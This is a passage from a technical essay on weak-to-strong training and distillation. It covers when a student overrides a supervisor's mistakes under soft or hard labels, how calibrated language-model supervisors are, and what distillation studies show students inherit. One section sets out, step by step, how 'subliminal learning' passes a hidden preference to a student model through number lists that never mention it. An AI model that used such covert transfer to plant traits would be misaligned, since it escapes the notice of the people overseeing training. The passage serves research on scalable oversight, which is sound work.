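On the question "Is a whale a fish?", the supervisor wrongly gave "yes" 0.6, a margin of 0.1 over 0.5. A student that starts at 0.7 for "no" has starting log-odds z<sub>0</sub> of about 0.85. It keeps its answer under the soft label if k is above 0.12, but under the hard label only if k is above 0.59. With k = 0.3, the student ends at 0.57 for "no" under the soft label and 0.39 under the hard label.

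Real training runs rarely include this exact penalty, but they often stop early, which similarly limits how far the student moves. Burns and colleagues, for example, trained on their language tasks for only two passes through the data. If the whale student's log-odds follow the gradient in tiny steps with no penalty, both labels eventually flip its answer, but the soft label takes about 3.2 times as long. If training stops between those two points, the student overrides the mistake only if the label is soft.

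Neither a penalty nor early stopping can distinguish a student's knowledge from its biases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies a related regression problem, in which a weight sets how much the final estimate relies on the student's original data versus the weak labels. Both sources are biased, and generally no weight recovers the true function.

### Counting the overridden mistakes

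Suppose a calibrated supervisor labels 1,000 two-answer questions at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence in its answer | Questions | Expected mistakes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 0.05 |

The supervisor makes 190 mistakes, nearly half of them on the 200 questions where it was close to guessing. Suppose for now that the student starts with the right answer to every question and is equally confident in each.

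With soft labels, if kz<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, the student overrides the 90 mistakes made with confidence 0.55 and repeats the other 100. If kz<sub>0</sub> is 0.3, it also overrides the 75 made with confidence 0.75 and repeats only 25. With hard labels, it repeats all 190 in both cases, because kz<sub>0</sub> is below 1/2. Once kz<sub>0</sub> passes 1/2, the student overrides all 190 with either kind of label.

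Sampled labels do worst here if the experimenter draws one label per question and reuses it. Each sampled label has a margin of 1/2, like a hard label, but more of them are wrong, about 259 on average, and the student copies all of those mistakes.

### The cost of ignoring unsure labels

The same condition applies when the student starts with the wrong answer. A correct label changes the student's answer only if the label's margin is larger than k times the student's log-odds for the wrong answer. Of the 200 questions the supervisor answered with 0.55 confidence, it got 110 right and 90 wrong. None of those labels, correct or wrong, would change the answer of a student with a kz<sub>0</sub> of 0.1.

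The net effect depends on how much the student already knew. The table gives the expected number of right answers out of 1,000, assuming that the student's starting accuracy is the same at all three levels, that its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, and that it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

| Student's starting accuracy | Hard labels | Soft labels, kz<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 | Soft labels, kz<sub>0</sub> = 0.3 |
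|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 810 | 900 | 975 |
| 70% | 810 | 840 | 825 |
| 50% | 810 | 800 | 725 |

Where the student ignores the label, its own accuracy replaces the supervisor's. With kz<sub>0</sub> at 0.1, it ignores only the labels given with 0.55 confidence, so soft labels beat hard ones if the student was already right on more than 55% of those questions. With kz<sub>0</sub> at 0.3, it ignores 500 labels that are 67% accurate, so for soft labels to beat hard ones, the student must have been right on more than 67% of those questions. Soft labels are therefore a worse choice for a student that starts out with low accuracy on the task.

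If the student and supervisor are both calibrated, make unrelated mistakes and choose between two answers that are equally likely in advance, the best way to combine their opinions is to add their log-odds. The student should then override the supervisor whenever its own log-odds are larger. For small margins the supervisor's log-odds are about 4m, so the override condition is nearly right when k is 1/4. The approximation fails for confident labels. At a margin of 0.45 the log-odds are 2.9 but 4m is only 1.8, so the student would override such labels too readily. With hard labels and the same k, the student keeps a right answer only if its initial confidence in that answer was above 88%, however unsure the supervisor was.

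### Questions the student cannot tell apart

A student often has to treat similar questions alike. Suppose ten questions look identical to it and have the same right answer. It then gives that answer the same probability q on all ten. The gradient is the sum of the differences between q and each label, which is zero when q equals the average label. Without a penalty, the student gets all ten right if the labels give the right answer more than 1/2 on average, and all ten wrong otherwise.

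Hard labels therefore act as a majority vote. Soft labels act as a vote in which each label counts in proportion to its margin, and this can help or hurt:

| Supervisor's mistakes | Probability given to the right answer | Soft average | Hard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.6 on six questions, 0.05 on four | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Unsure | 0.95 on four questions, 0.45 on six | 0.65 | 0.4 |

When the supervisor is confident in its mistakes, the six correct labels have a combined margin of 0.6 and the four wrong ones a combined margin of 1.8, so soft labels teach the student the wrong answer even though most of the labels are correct. When the supervisor has little confidence in its mistakes, four confident correct labels outweigh six wrong ones, and only the student trained on soft labels learns the right answer.

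Soft labels work better when the supervisor is calibrated within the group. Suppose the student cannot tell three questions apart, one labelled with 0.95 confidence and two with 0.55, and each label is right as often as its confidence implies, independently of the others. Training on hard labels amounts to a majority vote, which is right 77% of the time, while soft labels give a weighted vote that always follows the 0.95 label and so is right 95% of the time.

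But calibration across the whole dataset does not guarantee this, because a supervisor can be overconfident on questions with negations and underconfident elsewhere, and the two errors can cancel in the overall figures. The relevant calibration is within the groups of questions that this student lumps together, and a student with better features will group the questions differently. Li and Cai likewise find that the best supervisor can depend on the student.

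Shared mistakes are also harder to override than isolated ones, because the student's prior knowledge counts only once while the effects of the labels add up. With a single penalty on the group's shared log-odds, the student keeps the right answer only if ten times the amount by which the average label falls below 1/2 is less than kz<sub>0</sub>. The soft labels with confident mistakes fall below 1/2 by 0.12 on average, so kz<sub>0</sub> must exceed 1.2. For a hard label on one isolated question, kz<sub>0</sub> only has to exceed 0.5.

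### How confident language models are when they are wrong

Whether soft labels help depends heavily on whether the supervisor tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Burns and colleagues say their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but the probabilities from chat models are often much less useful.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the probabilities that several open models give to a question's allowed answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B, a chat model with four billion parameters, was right on 84% of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In nine of the groups, which together contained about 71% of its mistakes, the average confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places. In the least confident group, the average was still 0.939, although only 55% of the answers were right.

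Soft labels from this model would be almost identical to hard ones. Its confidence contains some information, since a correct BoolQ answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in about 82% of random pairs. But that information is mostly in tiny differences between probabilities near 1, which are too small to matter much without a higher temperature. The problem varies between models. The nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 had calibration errors of only 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points on the four classification tasks.

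When asked to give their confidence as a number, newer models also often report high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models from six laboratories on questions whose evidence was buried. The models stated a confidence for 167 wrong answers. It was at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15. Under a provisional rescoring that reclassified some of the wrong answers, the share at 80 or above fell to about half. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

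A more capable supervisor is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester on the benchmark's measure of calibration.

Models can also be overconfident and still rank their chances of success sensibly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability of success for each. Its probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle.

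*ConfidenceBench*, the study by Khaitan and colleagues, and the buried-evidence study all use stated confidence, which need not match the probabilities in a soft label. These studies matter most when a supervisor's probabilities are unavailable, since an experimenter might then turn a stated 90% into a label of 0.9. How the model is asked can distort that number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when presented as the user's to as high as 60% when presented as the model's. The models' confidence in their own answers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

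The supervisor's confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives this as a reason to filter weak labels by other means.

### What fine-tuning does to the supervisor's confidence

Weak-to-strong supervisors are usually fine-tuned on correct answers first, and several studies find that this greatly improves a chat model's calibration. To measure expected calibration error, they sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching the correct answer. Figures are in percentage points.

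| Model and task | Original chat model | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks (Xie and colleagues) | 16.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, commonsense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, commonsense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe prompts from a new dataset (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

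In the second study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 500 examples per task. The improvement carried over to datasets the models had not trained on.

On BoolQ, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 14.9 to 1.3 points. Afterward, the two least confident groups of answers had average confidences of 0.61 and 0.76 (margins of 0.11 and 0.26) and contained about 62% of the remaining mistakes. A student with a kz<sub>0</sub> of 0.3 that trained on soft labels could override most of those mistakes, but few of the original model's. The supervisor's most recent training can therefore determine whether the choice between soft and hard labels is important or almost irrelevant.

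Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. Cross-entropy training matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning keeps moving probability towards whichever answer earns more reward. GRPO slightly lowered calibration error, mainly because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed close to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had a similar result, with an average error of 11.7 points.

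Yaldiz and colleagues point to another cause. A model trained with GRPO reasons in writing before it answers, and the last token only repeats the conclusion of that reasoning. The probability of that token is therefore close to 1 even when the reasoning could easily have gone the other way. Soft labels taken from a reasoning model's final token would be nearly hard.

Reinforcement learning does not always cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict outcomes that are partly random, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, but two other methods, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the overconfidence to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, and removing that step fixed the problem. Xie and colleagues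 include PPO in their theoretical argument, but their experiments test only GRPO and DPO.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also leave a model poorly calibrated. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on five multiple-choice tasks and measured calibration errors between 9.5 and 20.5 points afterwards. On BoolQ the error was 9.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the fine-tuned Qwen model. They attribute the overconfidence to training examples whose answers the model already knew. On those examples, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until it averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained on material the model did not know, confidence and accuracy rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

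This fits the earlier argument that targets of probability 1 keep pushing confidence up. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 112 combinations (only 43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (only 47 significant). In one case, a measure of how well confidence identifies mistakes dropped by 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next.

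The correlation between models' confidence and their performance also depends on the subject. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), it was about 0.8 on science tasks but negative on commonsense tasks and tasks about word meaning. Fine-tuning did not remove the difference. If the same pattern holds within groups of similar questions, soft labels on commonsense tasks would give the most weight to the supervisor's wrong answers.

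Yao and colleagues proved that a supervisor's calibration also affects the student's. In experiments, they trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to judge which of two replies was less harmful. As the supervisor got larger, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, and larger students tended to be worse calibrated. So a better supervisor did not always produce a student with more trustworthy probabilities, which matters if that student later supervises another model.

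### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to group a student's overrides by the supervisor's confidence in each mistake. The override condition is therefore a prediction about weak-to-strong training, supported only by indirect evidence.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but they did not separate confident mistakes from unsure ones. They also made artificial labels by flipping correct answers. In one version they flipped answers to the questions on which the strong model trained on correct answers was least sure, and in another they flipped those it got right most confidently. The results varied widely between types of error, even though every set of labels had the same accuracy. Those two versions change something like the student's starting log-odds, z<sub>0</sub>, but not the supervisor's margin.

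Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do use the probabilities of both models. They begin with the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities,

$$c_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_1(i \mid x)\,p_2(i \mid x) ,$$

where N is the number of questions, and then correct for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. If both models give the same wrong answer 0.9 on a two-answer question, it contributes 0.82 to the sum, while 0.55 from each contributes only about 0.5. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where this measure found them less similar to their supervisor. That is what one would expect if a student can correct a supervisor only where it knows something different. But the measure averages over all questions, including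 those the supervisor gets right, so it cannot show whether unsure mistakes are easier to override.

The missing analysis would need little new data, because Burns and colleagues already save the supervisor's probabilities on the test questions. A researcher could group the supervisor's mistakes by margin and count the overrides in each group, once for a soft-label student and once for a hard-label student. With soft labels, overrides should become rarer as the margin grows. They might also become rarer with hard labels, because questions that the supervisor gets wrong by a large margin may be difficult for the student as well, which would lower z<sub>0</sub>. The researcher would therefore test the condition by checking whether the gap between the two students is widest on the mistakes the supervisor was least sure of.

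## What distillation experiments show

The teacher in a distillation experiment is usually at least as capable as the student, so researchers rarely count the teacher's mistakes. They measure other things that a student can pick up, such as similarities between classes, facts the teacher memorised, or a preference for cats. Soft labels transfer some of these more than hard labels do, and others less. In most of these studies "hard label" means the correct answer from the dataset, but in a few it means the teacher's own output.

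### Resemblances between classes

In an early experiment on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 mistakes on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the small one benefited from this without seeing any shifted images.

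Like the student that learned to recognise 3s without seeing one, a student trained only on 7s and 8s learned about digits missing from its training data. It got 47.3% of the full test set wrong, but only 13.2% after the researchers reduced its tendency to answer "7" or "8". Hard labels could not have taught it anything about the other eight digits, because every label would have been a 7 or an 8.

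Hinton and colleagues also trained a speech recogniser to match short slices of audio to 14,000 possible sound categories. Trained on all 2,000 hours of data with correct labels, it was right on 58.9% of test slices. Trained on 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% with correct labels and 57.0% with soft labels from a model trained on all of the data. The soft labels recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost by using less data. The paper uses "hard" for the correct labels, and Hinton and colleagues did not train a student on the teacher's top answers.

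In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They trained networks on 50 photos per class and varied both the labels and how they chose the photos. The table gives test accuracy.

| Labels | Hardest photos | Random photos | Photos of the best difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 7.0% | 28.5% | 38.1% |
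| One soft label per photo | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| A new soft label for each altered copy of a photo | 58.2% | 58.1% | 59.2% |

The choice of photos changed accuracy by 31 points with class labels and by about one point with the most plentiful soft labels. Training on the full dataset with the same compute gave 62.5% accuracy. The soft labels supplied much of the information missing with the omitted photos, because the teacher had already learned it. A weak supervisor's soft labels would also add information from outside the student's training questions, but some of it would be wrong.

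### Facts the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová asked whether soft labels contain arbitrary facts that a teacher has memorised, as well as general patterns such as resemblances between digits. They gave random labels to random inputs, so there was no rule to discover, and trained a teacher until it had memorised them. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of the inputs and tested it on the others.

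In the paper's largest experiment, the teacher was a copy of the language model GPT-2 that memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. The student, another copy of GPT-2, trained on the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. When it trained on 20% of the sequences, it gave the memorised class for 21.3% of the sequences it had not seen. When it trained on 80%, that figure rose to 65.2%. Random guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time.

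A linear classifier with two classes shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has d weights, written as a vector w, and its log-odds for an input x are the weighted sum w·x. The two formats then give the student different information about each training input:

$$\text{soft: } w\cdot x_i = v_i \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } \operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_i) = y_i .$$

A soft label gives the log-odds v, and so one linear equation in d unknowns. With d independent examples, the student can solve for every weight and then reproduce the teacher's answer on any input. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary the input is on, and many different sets of weights are consistent with the same hard labels.

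Such a teacher can memorise at most about 2d random labels. With d = 1,600, that is about 3,200 facts, while the student needs only about 1,600 soft labels to recover the teacher's weights. Behrens and Zdeborová trained students on 80% of the facts a teacher had memorised. Once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 facts, the students were more than 99% accurate on the 20% they had not seen. The task has only two answers, so the information came from the exact size of each probability, not from a ranking of the less likely answers.

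With more classes, the small probabilities matter a great deal. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this by deleting parts of the labels in a task with 100 classes:

- They set the smallest of the 100 entries in each label to zero. Where the student would otherwise have learned the teacher's whole function, this alone badly reduced its accuracy on unseen facts.
- They deleted the entry for one class from the labels of every example belonging to another class. The student then did badly on unseen facts from that class and almost normally on the rest.
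- They removed all the training examples of one class but kept its entries in the other labels. The student still did well on that class.

The last result is similar to Hinton's missing 3, except that these labels have no visual resemblance to encode. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only a teacher's few most probable answers would block this kind of transfer.

The comparison students trained on the dataset's class labels. In the small networks, the teacher fitted those labels perfectly, so its top answers would have been the same. The result therefore holds whether "hard label" means the dataset's label or the teacher's top answer.

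They also tested a task that does have a rule, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. They trained teachers on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped one after it had memorised these sums but before it had learned the rule. At temperature 10, its students recovered sums that the teacher had memorised but they had not seen. On sums outside the teacher's training set, they failed as the teacher did, even after training five times as long. At temperature 0.1, where the labels were almost hard, the teacher no longer affected the results, and students given enough data eventually learned the rule that the teacher had not learned.

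This is the strongest evidence in the distillation literature that soft labels can make a student fail where its teacher fails. But the teacher had memorised its training sums, so the top answer in every training label was correct and the nearly hard labels were in effect ground truth. A weak supervisor's hard labels contain mistakes, so hardening them would not free the student from the supervisor's failures to the same extent.

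### Which properties of the teacher the student inherits

A teacher has habits, such as ignoring colour, that do not appear in any single label. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked for such habits in students trained on both soft and correct labels, and compared them with independent students trained on correct labels alone.

In the colour experiment, the teacher was an image classifier trained on photos with altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It gave the same answer to an original photo and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. Without training on recoloured photos, a distilled student did so 82.1% of the time and an independent student 71.3%. Students distilled from a teacher that also lacked this training did so considerably less often.

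The students also inherited some of the teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues altered photos slightly so that they fooled the teacher. These photos fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. Photos designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general.

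Another experiment involved a bias that a supervisor could plausibly have. The task was to identify gender from photos of faces. The teacher was more accurate overall than a student trained alone, but did relatively badly on faces from one racial group. The student's training photos were chosen so that it would treat all groups about equally, and it did when trained alone. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but raised it less for the group on which the teacher did badly.

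Ojha and colleagues explain these results geometrically. A probability indicates how far an example is from the boundary between two classes, so a student that matches enough probabilities must have nearly the same boundary as the teacher. For linear classifiers, matching the probabilities means solving the same system of equations as in the memorisation example. For neural networks, they measured how much the teacher's and student's decision regions overlapped on coloured digits, which only the teacher had trained on. The overlap was 0.42 for an independent student and 0.67 for one distilled from the teacher's probabilities.

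The transfer was weaker between different types of network. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, which processes images through small local filters, the student picked up less of the teacher's insensitivity to colour and almost none of its weakness to altered photos. None of the experiments trained a student on the teacher's top answers alone, so they cannot show how much of the transfer depended on the teacher's probabilities.

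### Students that do not match their teachers

The geometric explanation assumes that the student fits its labels. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that the student often doesn't fit them, even when it could. They trained students only on soft labels and measured how often teacher and student gave the same top answer.

A student copied its teacher almost exactly on an easy task, classifying digits. The teacher, a small classifier trained on 200 images, was about 85% accurate, and an identical student agreed with it on more than 99% of test images after training on its labels for hundreds of thousands of others. Copying worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, where a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test photos, even with 50,000 extra synthetic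 images. This student started out more accurate than its teacher, so its accuracy fell as the extra images brought it closer to the teacher.

Students failed to match their teachers mainly because training didn't find a solution that would. In one experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the photos it had trained on. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83%. A student with the teacher's weights would have agreed on every photo. When Stanton and colleagues started the student at a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher weights or less, training led to a different and worse solution.

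The experiments also varied which photos the teacher labelled. Students that learned from photos the teacher had not trained on copied the teacher more closely, but were less accurate, than students that learned from the teacher's own training photos. Weak-to-strong experiments also use questions the supervisor has not trained on, which may likewise make the student copy the supervisor more closely.

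Close copying helps when the teacher is much better than the student. When the teacher averaged the predictions of three networks, students that agreed with it more tended to be more accurate. But the relationship is not reliable. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made language models agree more with their teachers on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, while the correlation between agreement and performance was weak and not statistically significant.

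### How the student's confidence departs from the teacher's

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared students' confidence with their teachers' on individual examples in more than 20 settings. In image tasks, students were typically even less confident than their teachers where the teachers had low confidence. In most of the language tasks, students were even more confident than their teachers where the teachers had high confidence. This pattern also appeared when the student and teacher networks were identical, so the student's size cannot explain it.

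They trace it to the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression, the student learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most. If λ measures that variation, a teacher trained for time T has learned a fraction 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup> of the pattern in its labels along that direction. A student that then trains for time t on the teacher's predictions learns

$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

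of the original pattern. Suppose both train for a time of 3. Along a strong direction with λ = 1, the teacher learns 95% of the pattern and the student 90%. Along a weak direction with λ = 0.1, the teacher learns 26% and the student only 7%. The student therefore relies on strong directions even more than its teacher did. If it trained forever, it would match the teacher exactly.

This can remove errors. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 training photos the wrong label, the teacher had low confidence on those photos and the student had even less. The student was 3% more accurate than its identical teacher. Random wrong labels mostly affect weak directions, which is why both models were slow to learn them. But a supervisor's systematic mistakes could lie along strong directions, and the same bias would then make the student learn them early.

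Distillation did not always help. When the teacher had fitted only half of its training data, its student did worse than one trained on the dataset's labels. Switching to the dataset's labels partway through training improved the result, but a weak-to-strong student has no such labels to switch to.

### Soft labels with little information in them

A soft format does not guarantee that the probabilities are informative. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied teachers trained with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

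$$y_k^{\mathrm{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K} .$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The teacher learns to treat all wrong answers as equally unlikely, so its labels no longer show that a particular 2 looks like a 3.

On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% versus 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% versus 0.74%). Both students trained on the correct labels as well as their teacher's probabilities. In a second experiment, on small photos in ten classes, students trained only on the teacher's probabilities. Students of a teacher trained with smoothing did no better, and sometimes worse, than models trained directly on smoothed correct labels.

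Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the outputs of a teacher trained with label smoothing contained about individual training images from two classes. Late in training, the estimate was slightly above one bit, which is just enough to identify the class. By then, the teacher's soft labels contained almost no information beyond what a hard label would provide.

Smoothing nevertheless improves calibration. On CIFAR-100, it cut one network's expected calibration error from 15.0 percentage points to 2.4, while adjusting the temperature of a network trained without smoothing cut it to 2.1. Two supervisors can therefore be equally well calibrated while one has far more information in its lower-ranked answers. When choosing soft labels for a task with many answers, it is worth checking both calibration and how the lower-ranked answers vary between examples.

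### Text the teacher memorised

Borkar and colleagues found the clearest case of hard labels transferring more. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They then trained students with 1.4 billion parameters in two ways:

- The soft student read the original passages and matched the teacher's probabilities for every next token, at temperature 2.
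- The hard student trained on new passages. The teacher read the first 50 tokens of each original and wrote the other 206, always choosing its most probable token.

A "hard label" in this study is a whole sequence generated by the teacher. Each token is the teacher's top choice given the tokens it has already written, which may differ from the original text.

A model counted as having memorised a passage if it reproduced the second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, a small model fine-tuned directly on the original text 0.17%, and each student 0.07%. The soft student had memorised about 70% of the passages that the hard student had. Most were predictable passages that models of this family memorise easily.

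The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the directly fine-tuned small model had not. The soft student reproduced 18 of them (0.9%) and the hard student 50 (2.6%). Both counts are small, but if the passages are independent, the gap of 32 is about four times the variation expected by chance.

The teacher has memorised these passages, meaning that its first 50 generated tokens are identical to the original ones. Both students therefore trained on the same words in the part that the test measures. In that part, the hard student was trained to give each word a probability of 1, while the soft student was trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities. The rest of their training data differed, which could still have affected the gap between them.

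Borkar and colleagues think soft labels reduce memorisation because they let a small model stay uncertain. They examined 696 passages that the teacher and the directly fine-tuned small model had both memorised but the student trained on soft labels had not. The fine-tuned model gave the right words high probability even though its predictions were otherwise spread over many options. The student was also uncertain, but its training had not forced up the probability of the right words. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

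This agrees with the earlier gradient argument. It also suggests that soft labels can be harder to copy in full when the student is much smaller than the teacher. A weak-to-strong student is larger than its supervisor and can more easily represent the supervisor's probabilities, so the advantage of soft labels in this experiment may not carry over.

### Traits that pass through sampled numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a language model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeat it with open models:

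1. The researchers instruct a model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model, without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the fine-tuned model many questions about its favourite animal and count how often its answers contain "cat".

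The student trains only on samples from the teacher's probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes how likely it is to generate each digit, and the student can learn that change from thousands of lists.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a small number of positions in the lists where the teacher with the instruction and the ordinary model would predict different digits. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

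Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student trains. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights W<sub>0</sub> unchanged and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training with a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. When Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights, the effect disappeared.

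The prompt mattered as much as the rank. One student was trained with a standard opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name. The effect also varied between models, appearing in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same conditions apply there.

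Nief and colleagues also varied the teacher's sampling temperature, in effect comparing hard labels with sampled ones. Cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable digit, while eagles transferred better at higher temperatures.

The proposed explanation is that the best format depends on the teacher's confidence at the positions where the two models differ. Hard labels, which record only the teacher's top choice, can exaggerate a small difference or remove a larger one. Suppose the teacher's trait raises the probability of a digit from 0.48 to 0.52, and the only alternative is one other digit. The hard label changes every time, while a sampled label changes in about 4% of draws. If the trait instead raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the hard label stays the same, while a sampled label changes in about 10% of draws.

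### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree less once they are sorted by what the student inherited.

| What the student inherited | Study | Format that transferred more | What "hard" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblances between classes | Hinton and colleagues | Soft | Ground truth |
| Memorised facts it never saw | Behrens and Zdeborová | Soft | Class labels, which matched the teacher's answers |
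| Memorised text it trained on | Borkar and colleagues | Hard | Text generated by the teacher |
| Indifference to colour, bias | Ojha and colleagues | No comparison of the teacher's own labels | Ground truth |
| A favourite animal | Nief and colleagues | Hard or sampled, depending on the animal; soft not tested | Text generated by the teacher |

The two memorisation studies tested different things, although they look the most contradictory. Behrens and Zdeborová tested students on facts missing from their training data. Hard labels for other facts carry no information about the missing ones, while soft labels can reveal the function that produced all the labels. The students in this study were usually the same size as the teacher and could represent that function. Borkar and colleagues tested students on passages that were in the training data, so the hard-label student was trained directly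 on the words it had to reproduce. Their soft-label student was about a ninth of its teacher's size and could not match it closely.

If a supervisor's mistakes follow from a general rule, such as ignoring negations, soft labels may help the student reconstruct the rule and repeat the mistake on new questions. If the mistakes are isolated, a hard label pushes the student towards each one more strongly than a soft label does. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many of the mistakes follow a rule and how closely the student can fit the labels.

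None of these experiments measures what share of the teachers' mistakes the students repeat, and overall agreement is a poor substitute. In one of the CIFAR-100 experiments by Stanton and colleagues, the teachers were right on 70.5% of test photos and the students agreed with them on 77.2%. These published averages are consistent with the students repeating anywhere from about 23% of the teachers' mistakes, if they matched every correct answer, to all of them, if every disagreement was on a photo the teachers got right.

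Most teachers in distillation experiments were as strong as their students or stronger. Copying a stronger teacher more closely usually improves a student's accuracy, so researchers had reason to prefer whichever label format made students do so. Many students in image experiments also started from random weights, so they lacked the prior knowledge that a pretrained student can use to override a wrong label.

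## What weak-to-strong experiments trained on and found

Burns and colleagues trained most of their students on soft labels and some on hard ones, but do not report training the same student on both, so their results show how far students copied a supervisor under each format but not how much the format contributed. Burns and colleagues also varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes, which had a very large effect.

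### The labels in each experiment

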